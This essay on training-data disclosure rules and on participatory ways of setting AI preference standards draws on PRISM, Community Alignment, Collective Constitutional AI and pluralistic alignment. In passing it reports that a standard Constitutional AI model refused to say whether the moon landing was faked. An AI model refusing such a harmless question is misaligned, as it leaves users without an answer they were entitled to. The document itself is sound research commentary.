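In its lawsuit over California's training data law, xAI called its datasets and their use "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). According to Popular AI, the company later added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. California's lawyers reply that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. In its brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute argues that large companies control most of the information about widely used systems, and that the law doesn't appear to burden xAI unduly.

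The argument for secrecy is more convincing for sources than for most of the record. A rival who learns that a filter kept 39% of Realist paintings and 2% of Pop Art doesn't get any of the pictures. Instructions for raters are a harder case, since good ones take effort to write and a competitor could copy them. Still, some developers publish theirs. Hugging Face released the prompt that Llama 3 used to grade pages for FineWeb-Edu, and other developers reused it.

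The free-speech question could also affect what developers can be required to disclose. xAI wants the strictest test, under which the state must show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is closely fitted to it. The judge who refused to suspend the law applied a less demanding test because he saw the summaries as likely commercial speech. If that approach survives the appeal, thresholds and pass rates are probably safer to require than an explanation of a developer's taste, because they are plain facts about a product.

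Disclosure can also lead to lawsuits. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge this risk for datasheets, and Shen and colleagues explain how it weakens AB 2013. A violation carries a civil penalty of up to $2,500 under California's unfair competition law, while an honest summary could help a photographer or publisher sue over copyright, so a company may reasonably decide that not disclosing is cheaper. LAION has faced lawsuits, and researchers found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the scrutiny of LAION may already have made developers more secretive.

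The LAION case is also the best reply to the objection. Publishing its data hurt LAION, but it also allowed researchers to find the images. Larger penalties for failing to disclose, such as the EU's, would give companies a stronger reason to publish. Most items in the record also carry less copyright risk than a list of sources, although a very low pass rate for one dialect could become evidence in a discrimination complaint.

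Some critics doubt that anyone will read the documents. Shen and colleagues cite the legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who argue that most people find the many mandatory disclosures neither comprehensible nor useful. Training summaries could easily have the same problem, since the checklist that Blankvoort and colleagues built to assess one has 242 measures. Most users never need to read the record, but it would be useful to a developer who is about to filter a new dataset with somebody else's scorer, as many did with LAION's. Gebru and colleagues also think dataset makers benefit mainly from writing the documentation, which can lead them to change how they collect the data.

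A short record can be false. Shen and colleagues compare AI disclosures with American food labels. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, and the agencies responsible later gave up such checks. Training data are harder to check than vitamin content, because an outsider can rarely work out from a finished model what its developer chose or rejected. If developers kept a random sample of the rejected material, an auditor could run the filter again and compare the pass rates with the published ones. The auditor could do this confidentially, so the developer wouldn't have to publish the data.

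## Who can challenge the choice of examples, and by what means

Contesting a dataset means that someone outside the team objects to its standard of what is good and gets a reason, a change or an alternative. A painter can complain that LAION's predictor keeps 0.3% of Abstract Expressionist pictures at a threshold of 6, but nobody has to answer. In *Bringing the People Back In*, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) consider transparency only a first step towards contesting a dataset. Citing earlier work, they argue that showing people the inside of a system is a Pyrrhic victory if those people can't change anything in it.

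Denton and colleagues also explain why objections tend to come late. The makers of a dataset make countless subjective decisions, but once other researchers build on it, people stop noticing those decisions and the dataset starts to look neutral. LAION's predictor is a good example, since a developer can use it from a software toolbox without ever hearing of the contest voters. Denton and colleagues want researchers to write the histories of such datasets by reading documents, interviewing the makers and observing laboratories. Taylor and colleagues did similar work when they reconstructed how Schuhmann built the predictor. Such work gives critics better arguments, but it doesn't give them any power over the next version.

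Direct objections have had little success with LAION, which has refused to remove artists' work from its datasets, according to Taylor and colleagues. Contributors can also leave, as some Unsplash photographers did, but this doesn't change the standard for choosing examples. Several research teams have therefore tried to involve more people in choosing them.

### Raters from 75 countries

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk to chatbots and judge the answers. Participants first described their values and wrote their own instructions for how an AI should behave. The researchers then asked each participant to hold six conversations, two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something people in their community disagree on. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening prompt,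 and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

Nobody told the participants what a good answer was, whereas InstructGPT's contractors followed OpenAI's instructions. Each rating is linked to the rater's profile, so other researchers can see who preferred what. The sample is still mostly white, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English.

People from different backgrounds often raised the same subjects. One cluster of prompts asking whether God exists came from seven religious and seven non-religious people. But they didn't always like the same answers. When Kirk and colleagues used only the ratings from Asia, one Llama model fell seven places in the ranking of 21 models. When they used only the ratings from Africa, a Mistral model rose seven places. Some of this may be chance, because the ranking also changed a lot between random samples of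 100 people.

The researchers then simulated a small group choosing a model for everyone. Each randomly drawn group picked the model it rated highest, and the researchers checked how well that model suited other people in the same country. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited the population badly, and groups of men tended to pick models that suited other people less well. When 100 white Americans chose instead of a representative 100, the US sample did better on average but its non-white members did worse, so a developer who looked only at the average would see an improvement.

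Kirk and colleagues did not train a model on these ratings, so PRISM shows that the choice of raters matters but not how it would change a model's answers. They also call this kind of participation "thin" because people who give feedback don't usually share in the profits.

### Answers the raters never saw

Recruiting more raters helps little if all the answers they see are alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model offers only secular answers, religious raters have no way to teach it what they want.

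To see how common this is, the team, mostly from Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday prompt, people chose between a balanced answer, two that leaned in opposite directions, and the ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. The analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular values, and "survival" (economic and physical security) versus "self-expression" (individual autonomy).

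In every country, some people favoured each combination of values. When tested in English, nearly all of the 21 models leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, and only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range.

The 41% figure is rough. Each person saw 20 prompts, probably about seven per dimension, so someone who clicked at random could easily look quite traditional or secular. The main analysis also left out every case where a person preferred Llama's ordinary answer, although those choices are the best evidence that the default suits some people. Still, neither problem explains why all 21 models lean the same way.

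As a remedy, the team asked one model for four answers at once "that represent diverse values", a prompt similar to those that had made other models' answers more varied. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether this helps in training. They took PRISM's prompts and had GPT-4o choose the answer closer to a given value, then trained Llama models on those choices. The models barely changed when trained on the usual answers, even when those came from 21 different models, but models trained on the varied answers beat the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. This is good evidence that the options matter, because the prompts and the judge stayed the same. But GPT-4o also judged the results, and no human choices went into the training.

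The dataset they then collected, Community Alignment, does contain human choices, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see where raters disagree. HH-RLHF, one of the preference sets that Bhatia and colleagues used, has only one rater per prompt. Raters also explained their choice in 44% of Community Alignment's comparisons, and a developer who wanted to give reasons for a standard could start with those explanations.

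### A thousand Americans write rules for a chatbot

Another approach is to ask the public for rules instead of ratings. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a model compares answers against a list of written principles, called a constitution, and learns from the results. Anthropic normally chooses the principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 1,002 American adults propose and vote on them. The sample matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but left out people who knew nothing about generative AI.

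Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on the online platform Polis. The researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and off-topic statements, which left 275. They also removed some that training couldn't achieve, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

So that a large group couldn't simply outvote a smaller one, software sorted participants into two groups, A and B, by how they voted. Each statement s then received a score for "group-aware consensus":

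GAC(s) = P(agree | A, s) × P(agree | B, s)

A statement that 90% of each group supports scores 0.81. One with 98% support in one group and 60% in the other scores only 0.59, even if a large majority supports it overall. The researchers kept the statements that scored above about 0.72 because this gave them 95 ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. About half of the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities.

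Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution, so any consistent difference between them very likely comes from the rules. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did about equally well on general knowledge and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists accept that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. Human raters favored the standard model on harmlessness by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons, though Huang and colleagues describe the two models as equivalent in their abstract.

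The public's model was also slightly worse at reflecting Americans' political opinions, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often. If so, people who were asked for rules wanted an impartial chatbot more than one that agreed with them. Training on their opinions instead of their rules would probably have produced a different model.

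It is less clear how closely the model follows any particular rule. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet studied it for models trained this way.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The consensus score only partly answers this objection, because it protects a minority that votes as one of the two groups but not a small minority spread across both. If 5% of each group object to a statement and everyone else agrees, the statement still scores 0.90. Divisive statements also drop out, as divisive pairs of pictures did in HPSv3. The process therefore works best for rules that few people would have contested. It also leaves the model to decide how to resolve conflicts between rules.

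### Several standards in place of one

A developer could also stop looking for a single standard, an approach researchers call pluralistic alignment. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes its three main forms. They are easiest to compare using the prompt "a house", for which most image generators produce a vaguely American house.

- **Overton pluralism** means giving every reasonable answer, either side by side or in one summary. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society finds acceptable. A generator might show four houses from different parts of the world.
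- **Steerable pluralism** means faithfully taking a particular perspective on request. A user who asks for a house in Lagos should get one that people in Lagos would recognise.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving answers in the same proportions as a chosen population would.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the third form as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where P_M is the model's probability of giving answer y to question x, and P_H is the share of people in group g who would give it. If 30% of the group would draw a flat, so should the model, about 30% of the time.

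Each form requires someone to make a decision. For the first, someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* warns that a badly drawn window can create false balance. For the third, someone has to choose the population to match. Matching a population makes more sense for tastes than for common misconceptions.

Steerable models give an individual the most power, because users can get an alternative without persuading the developer. But it is hard to tell whether the alternative is faithful. The editing models in *Exposing Blindspots* that turned photographs into drawings changed the images, but not accurately. Correct answers can also be misleading about faithfulness. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models followed organisations' own ways of making decisions, and in one domain, models that differed greatly in how well they did so were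 about equally accurate.

These forms can also require changes to training. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one small model trained to give several perspectives by itself, whereas an earlier system combined a general model with others trained for particular communities.

### How well an average score fits individuals

The case for judging pictures by several standards depends on how badly a single standard fits. Goree, Khoo and Crandall tested this in *Correct for Whom?* (2023), using AADB, a set of about 10,000 photographs that each have an average aesthetic score. They showed 165 people in the United States 100 pairs of these photographs and asked which one in each pair they enjoyed more. People could also say that they liked both, liked neither or found the two too different to compare.

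The researchers then used the average scores to predict each person's choices, predicting no preference when the two scores were close. The predictions were right 42.7% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing among the three outcomes. Accuracy for individuals ranged from 28.8% to 57.5%, and for 12 people the predictions were less accurate than guessing. This was a generous test, because the researchers chose the definition of "close" that gave the highest average accuracy.

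The original raters judged how aesthetic a picture was rather than how much they enjoyed it, which could explain some of the mismatch. But when Goree and colleagues calculated new scores from their own participants' choices, accuracy still ranged from 50% to 79%. So better ratings would raise the average accuracy, but the score would still fit some people better than others.

Personalisation didn't solve the problem either. The team adjusted an existing model to each person using 20 of their choices, then tested it on the other 80. Average accuracy hardly changed, but its standard deviation doubled, from 6.5 to 12.9 percentage points, so predictions got much better for some people and much worse for others. Twenty choices is very little data for learning someone's taste, and a method with more might do better. The study also tested only predictions about existing photographs, so it doesn't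 show what a generator tuned on personal scores would make.

Goree and colleagues found that age, gender, race, education and first language did not reliably predict whose judgements the average score would not match. *On the Role of Individual Differences* (2025), however, found that education was the main factor behind differing judgements of both photographs and artworks. Goree and colleagues recruited largely through a university mailing list, so they may have had too few people with little education to detect this effect. The two studies also addressed different questions, since groups can differ on average even if membership is a poor predictor of any one person's judgements. A developer who gave each demographic group its own scorer would probably still disappoint many people in every group.

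### What participants could decide

| Approach | Who takes part | What they decide | What others still decide | Change in outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Kirk and colleagues | 1,500 English speakers | What to ask and how good the answers are | Whose ratings to use, if any | Not tested |
| Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues | 3,603 raters in five countries | Which of four answers is best | Whose choices to use, if any | Shown with GPT-4o's choices, not the raters' |
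| Collective Constitutional AI, Huang and colleagues | 1,002 American adults | Which rules to propose and support | The cut-off, the final wording and any use in a product | Shown in a test model |
| Steerable pluralism | Any user | The perspective for their own request | Which perspectives the model learns | Varies by model |
| Personalised scores, Goree and colleagues | 165 people in the United States | Which pictures they enjoy | How anyone uses the scores | Predictions changed, no pictures generated |

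In the first three projects, people gave their input and researchers did the rest. Meta's project also had an external advisory group that commented on its design, which is closer to having a say in the standard itself. Of these approaches, only a steerable model lets someone who dislikes the result do something about it immediately.

### When inclusion does harm

Taylor and colleagues want developers to use measures that describe a picture without rating its quality, rather than a better universal score. LAION's predictor, for example, would be a measure of photorealism. The contest photographs it learned from already make such measures possible, because Murray and colleagues sorted some of them into 14 photographic styles, such as motion blur and long exposure. Artists could use these measures to look for a model that suits their work.

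Guo and colleagues' results show how much a score's label matters. They scored about 10,000 real paintings with HPSv3, and as a group the paintings would have ranked tenth of 12 on its leaderboard of image generators. That result sounds absurd if the score is labelled a measure of beauty, but unremarkable if it is labelled a measure of polish. Renaming the score wouldn't restore the pictures a filter removes, though. Taylor and colleagues also doubt that companies will make the change, because each wants to claim that its model is the best, not just the best for some purposes. Krea's "opinionated" model suggests that at least one company saw a market for the narrower claim.

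Taylor and colleagues are wary of adding more work by the people a dataset leaves out. LAION's data includes independent artists' work without their consent, and artists have already lost jobs to image generators. They also expect that favouring pictures of women could make it easier to generate sexual images of women without their consent. Denton and colleagues had a similar worry about collecting more data from people who are already heavily surveilled, and called it a form of "predatory inclusion".

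The point about consent is hard to dispute. Nobody has tested the predicted effect on sexual images by training generators with and without the pictures. The objection also applies much more to using people's work than to asking for their judgement. PRISM and Community Alignment paid people to say what they liked and didn't need to take anyone's photographs. A developer could let Nigerian raters help set a threshold without scraping Nigerian artists' portfolios, although a generator that has seen few Nigerian pictures won't learn to make good ones from ratings alone.

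### Who speaks for a culture?

It is also unclear which Nigerians should do the rating. *Exposing Blindspots* relied on two or three experts per country. Community Alignment has far more people per country, but the survey behind it found substantial disagreement within all five countries, so "the Indian preference" would be an average, with the usual problems of averages. The categories can be questionable too. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that their audit inherited the Metropolitan Museum's single department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, a grouping they trace to the colonial idea of "primitive art".

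Huang and colleagues avoided claiming that their participants "spoke for" any demographic group or the American public as a whole. That modesty seems right for a survey, because measuring how many people want something doesn't establish who has the authority to decide, say, how a generator should depict a religious ceremony.

Personal settings avoid the question by letting people choose only for themselves. They could also isolate people, who would see less of what others like and have no common standard to argue about. Guo and colleagues fear instead that a shared default will shift everyone's taste towards it. Both risks are guesses, because none of these studies followed users over time. Kirk and colleagues add that what people prefer isn't always good for them or for others, and that a group that talks things over may reach different conclusions from people who rate answers alone.

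### Common standards and a default for most users

Some standards should probably be common to everyone. PRISM's participants mostly agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. Most of the statements in Anthropic's experiment were also uncontroversial. But PRISM's participants disagreed widely about whether a model should reflect their own values, rating this at 54 on average. Huang and colleagues also point out that agreement on a principle can hide disagreement about what it requires. Nearly everyone wants a chatbot to be unbiased, but many would still disagree about whether a given answer about immigration is biased.

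People usually defend a single standard for matters of taste as a sensible default, because it saves most users from having to state their preferences first. Guo and colleagues accept such a default if the model follows explicit requests for something else.

Developers can test whether a model meets that condition, and some models don't. Guo and colleagues gave several generators 30 neutral prompts that named an emotion in just one place, then used BLIP to score how well each face showed it, from 0 to 1. DanceFlux, which its developers had tuned for general appeal, averaged 0.61 for happy faces but only 0.27 for angry ones. FLUX.1 Krea scored 0.60 and 0.65, so a model can have a strong house style and still follow a request.

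Even a model that follows prompts closely helps only people who can describe the look they want. Its default look therefore matters most to the people least able to describe an alternative. Letting them point to a picture they like, as Krea 2 does, may help more than a longer prompt.

The default may also suit fewer people than its defenders assume. In PRISM's American sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being someone's first choice when it appeared with three others. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, so it would be a reasonable default, but more than half the time people liked one of the other three answers at least as much.
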